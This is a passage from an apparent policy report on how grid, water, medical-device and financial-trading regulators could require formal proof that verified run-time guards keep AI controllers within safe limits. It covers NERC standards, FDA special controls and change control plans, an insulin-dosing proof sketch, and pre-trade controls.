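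Regional bodies such as Texas RE then audit companies for compliance. NERC can fine a company after giving it notice and the chance of a hearing, and the fine can take effect 31 days after NERC files it with FERC. The fine still applies during a FERC review unless FERC suspends it. It must reflect how serious the violation was and how promptly the company tried to fix it. FERC can also order a company to comply when it is "about to engage" in a violation, so it could act before a company switched on an unverified controller.

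A verification rule would be harder to audit than most. Rerunning a proof checker is easy, but somebody still has to decide whether the specification and assumptions suit the particular grid. Companies also spend little time on comparable paperwork today. FERC (2026) estimated in a February notice that each company covered by the supply-chain standard spends 30 hours a year documenting its compliance, or 12,000 hours across 400 companies. The original seL4 proof, by comparison, took roughly 40,000 hours. Even with AI reducing the work a proof takes, it would make sense for a supplier to prove a product once and for each utility to check that the proof fits its own network.

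The drafting team would also have to work around NERC's preference for specifying results rather than methods. According to FERC's notice, NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards "do not specify a technology or method to achieve compliance". Section 215 does not forbid naming a method, however, and NERC is sometimes fairly specific. One current proposal would require multi-factor authentication (logging in with more than a password) for remote access to some systems. A requirement for proof "or an equally strong quantitative argument" would be about as specific and would leave the choice of tools to the company.

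### What existing rules and guidance cover

None of the CIP standards in FERC's notice deals specifically with AI. NERC's operating standards apply regardless of how a company makes its decisions, so a transmission operator must respect the grid's limits whether a person, a conventional program or a neural network chose the action. The standards are also written for human control, since they require companies to staff their real-time control desks with NERC-certified operators.

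NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations includes a survey but imposes no requirements. It covers only narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task, so it offers little guidance on language models. It holds that the human operator should make the final decision. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, takes a similar approach and presents machine learning as a way to give operators real-time recommendations.

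An operator with the final say protects the grid only if they can tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Nobody can do that by eye on a large network, so the operator would use a conventional power-flow program to check whether the suggested switching is safe. Because the protection would come mainly from that program, a verification requirement could start with this check.

Nine security agencies from seven countries, led by the US agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, gave more detailed advice in December 2025. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there, because they can produce plausible but false information. By safety the agencies mean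 preventing physical harm to people and property. They are less concerned about small predictive models that run close to the equipment, and note that some industrial controllers already use them for tasks such as load balancing.

The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. They warn that people who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to take over, which weakens the case for depending on the operator alone. They also recommend setting safe operating bounds and going back to non-AI systems when the AI's performance drops below a threshold. This resembles the simplex design, except that the agencies ask for testing rather than proof.

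All of this advice is voluntary. The agencies also point out that existing international standards for AI mostly concern office computing, so a utility looking for a technical standard will find little. A NERC standard could make the operating bounds and the fallback mandatory, and require stronger evidence that they work.

NERC had the chance to propose a verification requirement in its CIP Roadmap, a review of its security standards that was released in January 2026 and set out to consider AI among other new technologies. *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) reports on a survey with 88 responses that ranked 21 risks. Supply chains came first and attacks on AI tools came 18th, but the results were close, so the exact order should not be given much weight. Attacks on AI tools are also a different problem from an AI making a dangerous mistake on its own.

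The recommendations that Buchanan lists cover matters such as remote access, communications over public networks and cloud services, but none calls for a standard on AI. One could still help, because NERC plans guidance on how to judge vendors' security assurances about their products, and a utility that received a vendor's proof would need similar advice.

The roadmap also shows where a verification rule based on the CIP standards would fall short. These standards sort systems into high, medium and low impact, and most requirements apply only to the upper two tiers. Georgoulis writes in *CIP Roadmap* that the grid depends increasingly on low-impact systems, including those at smaller solar, wind and battery sites. According to the American Public Power Association, NERC's Soo Jin Kim called the equipment outside the upper tiers a security risk.

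### When a vendor changes the model

Suppose a control centre uses an AI tool to recommend switching actions, and the vendor replaces the tool's neural network. CIP-010 covers changes to a system's configuration, and CIP-013 covers risks from suppliers. A utility could comply with both and still not know whether the new network is safe.

Both standards apply only if the tool belongs to a protected system. The main test is whether the tool's failure or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the grid needs. A tool that plans switching a day ahead probably wouldn't be covered. A tool whose advice operators follow in real time could be, because a bad recommendation might overload a line within minutes. A utility could argue, though, that its operators would reject the advice. FERC's estimates assume that CIP-010 and CIP-013 each create paperwork for about 400 of the 1,492 companies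 that NERC has registered in the United States.

If CIP-010 applies, the utility must keep a record, called a baseline, of the system's operating system, installed software, network ports and security patches. It must authorise changes to the baseline and check that they do not weaken certain security controls. CIP-013 requires a plan for managing risks when the utility buys a system. The plan must cover how vendors will disclose security vulnerabilities and how the utility will confirm that software is genuine and unaltered.

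| What the vendor does | Under CIP-010 | Under CIP-013 |
|---|---|---|
| Installs a new software version at the utility | The utility records the change and checks security controls | The utility's plan covers checking that the software is genuine |
| Replaces only the file containing the model's weights | The utility may miss it if the baseline does not list that file | The same checks apply if the utility treats the file as software |
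| Updates a model on the vendor's own servers | The baseline does not change | The utility learns of it only if the vendor has agreed to tell it |
| Supplies a genuine update that gives worse advice | The utility records the update but need not assess the advice | The update passes the checks |

The last row is the most worrying, because a vendor's digital signature shows where a model came from but not how well it handles power flow. It is also unclear whether a tendency to give bad advice counts as a "vulnerability" that the vendor must disclose. CISA and its partners want vendors to tell customers about any sign that an AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and NERC could make this a requirement in CIP-013. NERC already has an open project on supply-chain risk (Texas RE, 2025).

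A utility's employees can also cause such changes. Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy, describes a vendor turning on a new feature in a product that the utility approved two years earlier, and an employee connecting an approved tool to a new source of data. It suggests that utilities ask which changes to models, prompts, data and permissions can alter behaviour, and whether anyone tests those changes. A utility could add its models, prompts, data and permissions to its baseline. It would then know when to test again, but it would still be relying on tests.

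A verified guard would greatly reduce this problem, because its proof holds whichever model the vendor supplies. The utility would need to closely track only the guard, which CIP-010 handles well because it is an ordinary program with a version number.

### An illustrative requirement

The following wording is an illustration of what a standard built on such a guard might contain. NERC has not proposed it.

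1. A transmission operator shall not carry out a control action generated by an AI system unless a guard has determined that the action will keep voltage, frequency and line loading within a verified set of limits, both now and after the loss of any single element.
2. The operator shall hold a proof, or an equally strong quantitative argument, that the guard enforces those limits under stated assumptions.
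3. The operator shall monitor the assumptions and shall stop using the AI system if they no longer hold.
4. The operator shall repeat the verification before changing the guard, the limits or the assumptions.

The first clause covers actions that a person approves as well as those an AI carries out by itself, because otherwise a company could avoid the rule by having someone press a button to approve each action. It also specifies the required result, so a utility could use any AI and any kind of guard. Grid operators already run programs that check whether the network could survive the loss of a line or generator, so the calculation would be familiar. They would have to add proof that the program does the calculation correctly and allows for errors in its inputs.

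This requirement belongs in NERC's operating standards rather than the CIP standards, because it guards against bad actions whether or not an attacker caused them. It would then apply to transmission operators regardless of the 15-minute test or the impact tiers. This placement would also affect how companies seek relief, because NERC's procedure for technical feasibility exceptions, which FERC (2026) mentions in its March rule on virtual machines, is part of the CIP regime.

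Line loading would be the easiest of the three limits to enforce, because the power on each line changes almost in proportion to generation and demand. Voltage changes less proportionally, so the guard would need either a full power-flow calculation or an approximation with a proven margin of error.

Responsibility for frequency is harder to assign to one company, because everyone connected to the same grid shares the same frequency. A power station that fails hundreds of miles away can lower it whatever the AI does, so a company can promise only to limit its own effect. If a grid's frequency moved by 0.1 hertz for every 1,000 megawatts of imbalance, an action that created a 50-megawatt imbalance would move it by 0.005 hertz. A drafting team would do better to cap the imbalance that an AI's action may cause than to require the AI to keep the frequency within limits.

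A worse flaw in the wording is that the guard would have to reject some actions that are safer than doing nothing. If a storm has already overloaded a line, even a very good switching action may leave it slightly overloaded for a while. AI assistants for grid switching are most useful in this situation. The first clause therefore needs an exception for a grid that is already outside its limits, where the guard should allow an action if it reduces the largest violation and causes no new ones.

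### Incomplete models and unforeseen topology

Whether the guard protects the grid depends on how well its model matches the real network. For example, three identical lines, each with a limit of 400 megawatts, might carry power from a group of power stations to a city. The power divides equally among the lines in service. If one fails, the other two each carry half, so the guard can allow a total of up to 800 megawatts. If the lines now carry 600 megawatts in total and the AI proposes to raise this to 780, the guard allows it, because each surviving line would carry 390 megawatts after a failure.

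Suppose the utility's records of the lines are slightly wrong, and one of the remaining lines could take up to 55 per cent of the power after a failure. At that share it would carry 429 megawatts and overload. A guard that allowed for this error would limit the total to 400/0.55, or about 727 megawatts, and reject the proposal. This reduces the lines' usable capacity by about 9 per cent. A utility might accept that, and it could recover some of the capacity by measuring its lines more accurately.

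A mistake about topology, meaning which lines and switches are connected, does much more damage. If one of the three lines is out of service but the model shows it as working, the guard will still approve the AI's proposal. The two remaining lines will then carry 390 megawatts each, and if either fails, the last one will have to carry all 780 megawatts, nearly twice its limit. A guard could always assume that one line is missing from service, but it would then have to cap the total at 400 megawatts, half of what the three lines can safely carry, and no utility would want to run its network that way.

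Monitoring is a better answer. Before the AI acts, the model predicts 200 megawatts on each line, but the meters read 300, 300 and zero. A program that compares the predictions with the readings can detect the mistake, and the operator would then have to stop using the AI under the third clause of the illustrative requirement. Control centres already use programs called state estimators for this kind of comparison, but these can also fail. On the day of the 2003 blackout, the Midwest grid operator's estimator stopped giving reliable results because its model did not show that a line was out of service.

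Unforeseen grid layouts are another reason to verify the guard and leave the AI unverified. A grid with 186 lines can lose two of them in 17,205 ways and three in more than a million. Proving in advance that a neural network behaves well in every case would be a huge task. A guard can calculate an action's consequences for the grid's layout at that moment, so engineers have to prove only that its method of calculation is right for any layout. However, a guard that checks for one further loss cannot ensure that the grid will survive three at once.

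NERC already has a standard, MOD-033, for checking models of the grid against its actual behavior. FERC (2026) gave notice in February that NERC wanted approval for a new version, which covers models of steady conditions and rapid changes. Evidence gathered under this standard could support some of a guard's assumptions. But the standard applies to the models that engineers use for planning. A guard would need a live model that stays accurate from minute to minute, so a verification standard would have to set its own test of that model's accuracy.

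### Where NERC's authority ends

Even a good standard would leave out much of the electricity system. Section 215 excludes local distribution facilities and all of Alaska and Hawaii, and NERC generally applies its standards only to equipment at 100 kilovolts or above. State regulators would normally oversee an AI that manages the cables and transformers in a city's streets. States may set their own safety and reliability rules as long as these do not conflict with a NERC standard, so a state could require verification for local networks. A supplier might then have to satisfy many regulators.

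Local equipment can also affect the wider grid. If an AI controlled 200,000 home batteries of 5 kilowatts each and switched them all on at once, it would shift 1,000 megawatts, as much as a large power station produces. On the imaginary grid described above, that would move the frequency by 0.1 hertz. NERC's roadmap survey included this kind of risk, in the form of attacks on the systems that companies use to control many small devices together. NERC has authority over such a company only if it counts as a user, owner or operator of the bulk power system.

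Water utilities have no equivalent of NERC. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to use an existing power instead, issuing a memorandum that told states to assess cybersecurity during their regular inspections of public water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, supported by two water industry associations, and argued among other things that the EPA had imposed a new requirement without following the proper rule-making process. A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October.

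A requirement to verify AI in water treatment would face the same objection if the EPA based it on those inspections. NERC and FERC would have a much stronger legal position because Section 215 explicitly mentions cybersecurity and sets out how a standard becomes binding. A 2018 law requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their electronic systems and certify to the EPA that they have done so, but it does not require any particular protection. A bill introduced in Congress in 2024 proposed a standard-setting body for water like NERC. Without such a body, the EPA would probably need new legislation before it could require proof that an AI will not release too much chlorine into a town's water.

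## Medicine: how FDA device rules could require verification

Unlike NERC, the FDA can keep a product off the market until its manufacturer supplies enough evidence that it is safe. The amount of evidence it can demand depends on the device's risk class and route to market.

### Risk classes and routes to market

Devices fall into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk), according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Every manufacturer must meet general controls, such as reporting adverse events and running a quality system. For Class II devices, the FDA can add special controls, which are requirements specific to one type of device.

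Most manufacturers of Class II devices file a 510(k) notification. The FDA clears the device if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. If there is no suitable predicate and the risk is low or moderate, the manufacturer can make a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to create a new type of device in Class I or II. High-risk devices generally need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to produce clinical evidence.

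The FDA has authorized automated insulin dosing products through all three routes. It gave premarket approval to Medtronic's MiniMed 670G in 2016. In 2019 it granted a De Novo request for Tandem's Control-IQ, which created a new Class II device type. In 2023 it cleared the iLet through a 510(k).

Nearly all AI devices have come through the FDA's 510(k) route. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 1,195 of the 1,247 AI devices then on the agency's list, or 96 per cent, had done so. The list had grown to about 1,450 devices by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, and to 1,614 by September, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

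### Where a proof requirement could enter

The best opportunity to require verification comes when the FDA grants a De Novo request, because it then writes the special controls for that new type of device. Later manufacturers must meet those controls to use the 510(k) route, so a decision about one product can also bind those that follow it. A special control could require a proof, or an equally strong quantitative argument, that the device's software stays within stated limits under stated assumptions.

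The FDA already expects to use special controls in a similar way for AI devices that will change after they go on sale. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) says that if the agency authorises such a device through the De Novo route, the special controls might include specific requirements for the device's change control plan.

The first applicant would have to supply the proof, since the FDA could hardly write a control that the device under review fails. A company with a verified product would therefore gain from applying first, because controls modelled on its evidence would also bind its competitors. For an existing type, such as automated insulin controllers, the FDA would have to amend the controls in a public proceeding, and manufacturers with unverified products on sale would probably object. The special controls for insulin controllers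 require clinical data and reliable communication with the pump and glucose sensor, but not proof.

Premarket approval gives the FDA more freedom with each product. The agency must find a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and it can attach conditions to an approval, such as periodic reports. It could also require, as a condition, that the manufacturer renew its proof whenever it changes the software. But that condition would bind only that product, and few AI devices go through premarket approval.

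The third possibility is a consensus standard, which engineers and companies write through a standards body. If the FDA recognises a standard, a manufacturer can declare that its device conforms instead of arguing the point from scratch. Even a voluntary standard for proofs about medical software would be useful, because reviewers and manufacturers would agree on what a good proof contains. To make the standard compulsory, the FDA would have to write it into a regulation or a special control. It did this for quality systems in a rule issued in February 2024, which made most of an international standard, ISO 13485, part of American device law and took effect two years later.

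### Limits on what the FDA can ask for

Since 1997 the law has required the FDA to consider the "least burdensome" way for a manufacturer to support its submission. When deciding whether a device is substantially equivalent to its predicate, the FDA may request only necessary information, and Congress later defined "necessary" as the minimum required. A similar duty applies to premarket approval. A manufacturer could therefore argue that tests are enough and that a proof is an unnecessary expense.

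The FDA's best reply would be that tests cannot establish very low failure rates at a reasonable cost, and that proving a property of a small guard may be cheaper. The least burdensome principle can therefore favour proof in some cases. The FDA says change control plans would "often be least burdensome", because they save manufacturers from filing a new submission for each update. It could likewise offer proof as a way for manufacturers to avoid other work.

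The FDA could also recommend proof in guidance, which is much quicker to issue than a regulation. But guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law. Guidance still has some influence, because reviewers are likely to ask about what it covers.

The 510(k) comparison is a more serious obstacle. If the FDA cleared the predicate based on ordinary tests, the maker of a similar device can expect to supply ordinary tests too. If the predicate gives a dangerous result once in 10,000 uses, a new device that does the same meets the standard, even if a verified design could do far better. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, argue that gaps in evidence can pass down whole chains of predicates this way. A special control is the main way to stop this, because it applies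 regardless of what the predicate's maker had to show.

### The infusion-pump precedent

The FDA has tried once before to raise the standard of evidence for software across a whole family of devices. Those devices were infusion pumps, which deliver fluids such as painkillers, nutrients and insulin into patients at a controlled rate. From 2005 to 2009 the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving the pumps, according to its *White Paper* (2010). The reports included more than 500 deaths, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010), though a report does not establish that the pump caused the death.

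Manufacturers carried out 87 recalls over the same period. Recall classes are numbered in the opposite order to device classes, so Class I is the most serious. Fourteen of the recalls were Class I and 70 were Class II.

Formal methods could have caught some of the faults. In one pump, a software error called a "key bounce" sometimes made a single press of the zero key register as two, which could turn a dose of 10 into 100. Other pumps failed to sound alarms. But no proof about software would have prevented other problems, such as broken housings, sparks, and screens that left it unclear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms.

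The FDA decided that dealing with failures case by case had not worked. In draft guidance published in April 2010, it asked manufacturers for much more information about each pump's design. It also offered to analyse their source code before they applied for clearance. The FDA intended to turn the draft into special controls, which would have required makers of new and existing pumps to follow the recommendations or do something equivalent.

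The FDA issued the final guidance in December 2014, more than four and a half years later. In its notice in the Federal Register (2014), the FDA called the 2010 document a special control draft but stated that the final version does not "bind FDA or the public". The FDA kept most of its recommendations but dropped the plan to make them compulsory, at least in that document.

The guidance's main recommendation was that manufacturers submit a safety assurance case. *The Role of Evidence in the Review of Infusion Pumps* (Chapman, 2015), an FDA presentation, quotes the guidance as saying that the argument can be "deterministic, probabilistic, or qualitative", and that the evidence can include test data, analysis and expert opinion. A manufacturer could therefore submit a proof but did not have to.

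For some software faults, the guidance comes close to recommending an exhaustive check. For example, if a manufacturer finds that its program counted one place too far along a list, it should provide evidence that it looked for the same mistake in every list.

### A formally verified reference pump

The FDA also worked with the University of Pennsylvania and the Fraunhofer Center in Maryland on models and specifications that manufacturers could adapt to verify their own pumps, as FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Safety Research* describes. In *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software*, Kim, Ayoub and colleagues (2011) used this material to build a working prototype of a pump that gives pain relief at a steady rate and lets the patient press a button for an extra dose. Three of the paper's seven authors worked at the FDA.

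Kim and colleagues took the FDA's reference model, which had more than 50 states and 100 transitions, and rewrote it by hand as a set of timed automata, which are diagrams of a system's states with clocks attached. They also translated safety requirements into logical formulas, including one that ruled out extra doses while the pump was running its start-up tests. They then used a model checker, a program that examines every state a design can reach, to prove that the design satisfied the formulas. The model allowed the user to press any button at any moment, so the proofs did not assume that users would behave sensibly.

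A second tool turned the verified design into code, which the team ran on the hardware of a used pump. They had to write some of the connecting code themselves, and they tested the finished pump because the proofs did not cover that code.

The FDA's list contained 97 safety requirements, and the team proved 20 of them.

| Requirements | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proved for the design | 20 | The pump gives an alert if someone pauses it for too long |
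| Precise enough, but the model lacked the detail | 23 | The pump recalculates the remaining drug before each extra dose |
| Not suited to logic, but possible to check on the finished pump | 31 | Each log entry carries the date and time |
| Too vague, or about the pump's surroundings | 23 | Interruptions at low flow rates "should be minimal" |

Some requirements also lost part of their meaning when they were translated into formulas. One forbids extra doses while the pump is sounding an alarm, but Kim and colleagues' formula covers only the alarm for an unknown drug. This pump contained no AI, and its requirements came from the regulator. A rule requiring proof of everything on such a list would have been impossible to meet, so the FDA would need to choose the properties that matter most and state them precisely.

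The project does not seem to have changed what the FDA requires. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Generic Infusion Pump (GIP)* offers the material for academic research, does not claim that it is complete or correct, and leaves companies responsible for verifying their own products.

### Results of the pump initiative

Assurance cases worked reasonably well as a procedure. The FDA tried them on thirty 510(k) submissions between April 2010 and August 2012, and summarises the results in *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*. Manufacturers took longer to answer the agency's questions, but it cleared more pumps, companies withdrew fewer applications, and its own review time did not change significantly. The FDA also inspected all 20 registered manufacturers and reported that their results improved over time. For verified AI, these findings suggest that reviewers can handle structured safety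 arguments without delaying products much.

There is less evidence that pumps became safer. *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2019) examined 70 Class I recalls from 2001 to 2017. About 37 took place from 2012 to 2015, or roughly nine a year, compared with about three a year in the FDA's figures for 2005 to 2009. Recalls peaked in 2013 and then declined. Neither the rise nor the later decline shows whether the initiative worked. The rise may reflect faults that would have gone unnoticed without the FDA's inspections, and hospitals were still using older pumps.

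Software was also a smaller part of the problem than the FDA's early examples might suggest. Gao and colleagues attributed 17 of the recalls to software failures and 45 to hardware. But serious software faults have continued. In 2022 Smiths Medical recalled more than 118,000 syringe pumps because their software could malfunction, after reports of seven serious injuries and one death, according to the American Hospital Association's *Recalled infusion pumps may cause serious injury* (2022).

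### Clinical evidence and recalls for AI devices

Most AI devices have reached the market with much less evidence than a pump's assurance case is supposed to contain. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for registered trials and publications on all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. They could link only 34 devices (2.5 per cent) to a registered trial, and three to a study of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or serious illness.

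These figures probably understate the evidence. The researchers found registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they would have missed any that a manufacturer did not link. Most of the devices also analyse medical images, where an accuracy study may be reasonable. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a looser definition that counts any clinical performance study. Of the 903 devices in its sample, 505 had such a study, 218 did not, and the information was missing for 180.

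Manufacturers had recalled 7.8 per cent of the devices without a study and 2.6 per cent of those with one. This is a weaker argument for demanding evidence than it looks, because much of the difference disappeared when Ren and colleagues allowed for other features of the devices. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated the chance of recall within a year at 4.9 per cent without a study and 3.7 per cent with one. The uncertainty ranges, 1.6 to 16.8 per cent and 1.2 to 12.7 per cent, overlap almost completely.

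Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a clearer link between missing validation and recalls. They checked 950 devices against the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation, after adjusting for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general. Both studies include only a few dozen recalled devices. Companies that run clinical studies may also have fewer recalls because they are more careful in other ways.

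The causes of the recalls matter more for deciding whether proof would help. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) compared 162 recalls of AI devices with about 43,000 recalls of other 510(k) devices. Software design was the recorded cause of 42 per cent of the AI recalls, against 7 per cent of the others. Some of those faults might have violated a property that the manufacturer could have specified and proved. But a proof about software would not prevent people from using a device in ways the manufacturer had not intended, which was the most common problem Ren and colleagues found, affecting 12 of the 43 recalled devices.

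### Updating an AI device under a change control plan

The maker of an AI device may want to retrain it every few months, but a change that could significantly affect safety normally needs a new submission to the FDA. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission.

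The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025. In FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the agency recommends that a plan have three parts:

1. **The description of modifications** lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. They should be specific, limited and verifiable, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains. The maker of an insulin controller might plan to retrain its dosing model every month on data from new patients, without changing who can use the device.
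2. **The modification protocol** sets out how the manufacturer will collect the data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes acceptance criteria fixed in advance, such as a minimum accuracy for children as well as adults.
3. **The impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol keeps the risks under control. For the insulin controller, one risk is that a model retrained mostly on adults would become worse at dosing children.

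Before releasing an update, the manufacturer checks that the change is on the list and that it has followed the protocol. If so, it records the change in its quality system and releases the update. If the change is on the list but fails the acceptance criteria, the manufacturer will probably need a new submission. The 2024 version covers both updates that engineers install and updates that software makes automatically.

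The guidance is voluntary, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a manufacturer departs from the plan, its device will generally be "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. The 2022 law also lets the FDA set performance requirements for changes made under a plan, which would be a good legal basis for requiring proof.

The acceptance criterion could require a verifier to prove that the retrained network never proposes more than a stated dose for any combination of sensor readings within a given range. If the verifier found a counterexample or returned "unknown", the manufacturer would keep the old model. This would have an advantage over testing when updates are frequent, because a sound proof does not become less reliable with repetition. Suppose a statistical test passes an unacceptable model one time in 20. If a manufacturer tried 12 unacceptable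 models in a year, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent.

The protocol would need accuracy tests as well as a proof, because the manufacturer also has to show that the device still works well for its patients. The FDA's emphasis on testing across different patient groups would still apply.

A run-time guard would make this simpler. The plan could allow the manufacturer to retrain the AI but not to change the guard. For the safety property, the protocol would then only have to confirm that the guard is the same program the FDA reviewed. Any change to the guard would fall outside the plan and follow the normal rules.

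If one manufacturer added a verified guard in an update under its plan, its competitors would not automatically have to match it. When a competitor uses a device with a plan as its predicate, the FDA has to compare the new product with the version of that device it authorised before any changes under the plan. To require the guard from competitors too, the FDA would again need a special control.

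In January 2025, the FDA also published broader draft guidance for AI devices, covering their design, testing and monitoring after sale. It was still a draft in April 2026, when Tarver, the director of the FDA's device centre, said the centre planned to finalise it, according to MedTech Dive. It is on the "B-list" of the FDA's guidance agenda, which is for lower-priority documents. A final version could describe what a good proof looks like, but it would be no more binding than the guidance on pumps.

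### What can be proved about an insulin controller

Suppose a neural network reads a glucose sensor every five minutes and proposes an insulin dose, which a guard can block. Limiting a single dose is fairly easy, but the manufacturer would also have to prove that the limit keeps a patient safe over months of doses, each given while earlier insulin is still acting.

Let G be the patient's true glucose level, in milligrams per decilitre, and let I be the number of units of insulin that the pump has delivered but that have not yet acted. Assume that one unit lowers glucose by at most 50 and that, apart from insulin, everything else affecting the patient either raises glucose or leaves it unchanged. (The figures are again invented.) Now define

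L = G − 50I.

L is the lowest glucose level that the insulin already in the patient's body could cause. The specification requires that the patient's glucose, G, never fall below 70, and the guard allows a dose of d units only if L − 50d is at least 70.

The proof covers each event that can change L. When u units of insulin act, I falls by u and G falls by at most 50u, so L does not fall. When the patient eats, G rises and so does L. When the pump delivers a dose of d units, L falls by 50d, but the guard has already checked that L will stay at or above 70. So if L starts at 70 or more, it stays there after any number of doses, and so does G, which is never lower than L. The sensor does not measure G exactly, but the guard can use the reading minus the sensor's largest possible error.

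This argument works for any neural network, and a computer could check it in moments, but its assumptions about the patient may not hold. In the earlier pump example, the guard allowed a dose of 0.8 units while half a unit was still acting. Suppose the patient then goes for a run and becomes more sensitive to insulin, so that each unit lowers glucose by 75. The 1.3 units now in the body could bring a true level of 135 down to about 38, which is dangerously low. A guard that had assumed a figure of 75 would have allowed only about 0.37 units. Exercise can also lower glucose independently of insulin, which violates the other assumption.

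A more realistic model would include digestion, exercise and the delay before insulin acts. The FDA accepted such a model as evidence in 2008, when it agreed that researchers could test insulin-dosing algorithms on a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova instead of on animals. Running a controller on all 300 of the simulator's virtual patients is still testing. If none came to harm, and the virtual patients were a random sample of real ones, the tester could be 95 per cent confident only that the controller would harm fewer than about 1 per cent of patients. A proof would cover every combination of values within the model's ranges, but it would be much harder to produce than the one above.

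Clinical trials would still have to show that real patients fall within those ranges. If a trial of 600 people found nobody whose insulin sensitivity exceeded the assumed limit, the manufacturer could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one patient in 200 would exceed it. Among 100,000 users, the proof could still fail to cover up to about 500 people. Trials would also have to include people who exercise, fall ill, forget to report meals or wear the sensor badly, because a manufacturer cannot work out from equations how often these things happen.

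Trials would also have to show that the controller gives enough insulin, because a person with type 1 diabetes who goes without it can become seriously ill within a day. Among the pump recalls for which Gao and colleagues could identify the main harm, 36 involved too little of a drug and 18 involved too much. A manufacturer could add an upper limit on glucose to the specification, but a large meal can push glucose above almost any limit before insulin has time to act. Manufacturers would therefore have to rely mostly on trials to test how well the controller keeps glucose in a healthy range.

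Controllers that adapt to the patient raise a further problem. The iLet starts with only the user's body weight, so a guard for such a device would at first have to allow for a wide range of insulin sensitivities and restrict doses heavily. It could relax the limit as the device learned more about the patient. But if the guard took its estimate of sensitivity from the learning algorithm, the proof would depend on that algorithm being right. A safer design would let a doctor set the limit, or let the guard change it only by a simple rule that the manufacturer had verified separately and tested in trials.

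## Financial markets: how trading rules could require verification

Trading rules come closer to requiring run-time guards than the rules for the grid or medical devices. In the United States and the European Union, firms that trade by computer must have pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks that can block an order before it reaches a trading venue. Neither makes firms prove that these controls work, but a regulator that wanted proof could start with software that firms already run.

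### The American rules

The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It applies to brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system (a private trading venue), and to those that give customers such access. *§ 240.15c3–5* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a broker's controls to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, both for each customer and for the broker as a whole. The controls must also reject apparent duplicates and orders with an unreasonable price or size, whether the broker checks orders one by one or over a short period.

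The broker must keep these financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer's AI agent cannot replace them with its own guard. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that they comply.

The rule only requires controls to be "reasonably designed", and brokers choose their own limits. A broker could offer a proof as evidence that its controls are reasonably designed, and a chief executive who has to sign the certificate might welcome one. The SEC would probably have to amend the rule, after public notice and comment, to make proof compulsory.

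Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity), which the SEC adopted in 2014, covers exchanges, clearing agencies, larger alternative trading systems and other core parts of the securities market. These organizations must maintain policies reasonably designed to keep their systems secure, available and able to handle expected volume. They must also test and review those systems and report serious problems to the SEC. The regulation would be a suitable place for a requirement to verify an exchange's matching engine, the program that pairs buyers with sellers, but it does not cover trading firms' algorithms.

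### The European rules

In the European Union, Article 17 of the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) requires firms that use algorithmic trading to have effective systems and risk controls. A technical standard known as RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), sets out the details. The United Kingdom kept this standard after leaving the EU.

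Before using an algorithm, a firm must test it in an environment separate from live trading and check that it works correctly with the trading venue's systems. A person chosen by senior management must authorise its use. The firm must also set limits in advance on the algorithm's positions, the number of instruments and venues it trades on, and the price, value and number of its orders.

RTS 6 requires firms to use methods that "ensure" an algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner". No finite set of tests can meet this requirement if it is taken literally. A proof could meet it for a property the firm has stated precisely, but not for everything the firm might regard as unintended.

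Once the algorithm is running, the firm must monitor it in real time and have a kill function that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders. The firm must also stress-test its systems at twice the highest volume of messages and trades in the previous six months. The stress test shows whether the systems can cope with heavy traffic, but a faulty algorithm that quickly and reliably sends millions of unwanted orders could pass it.

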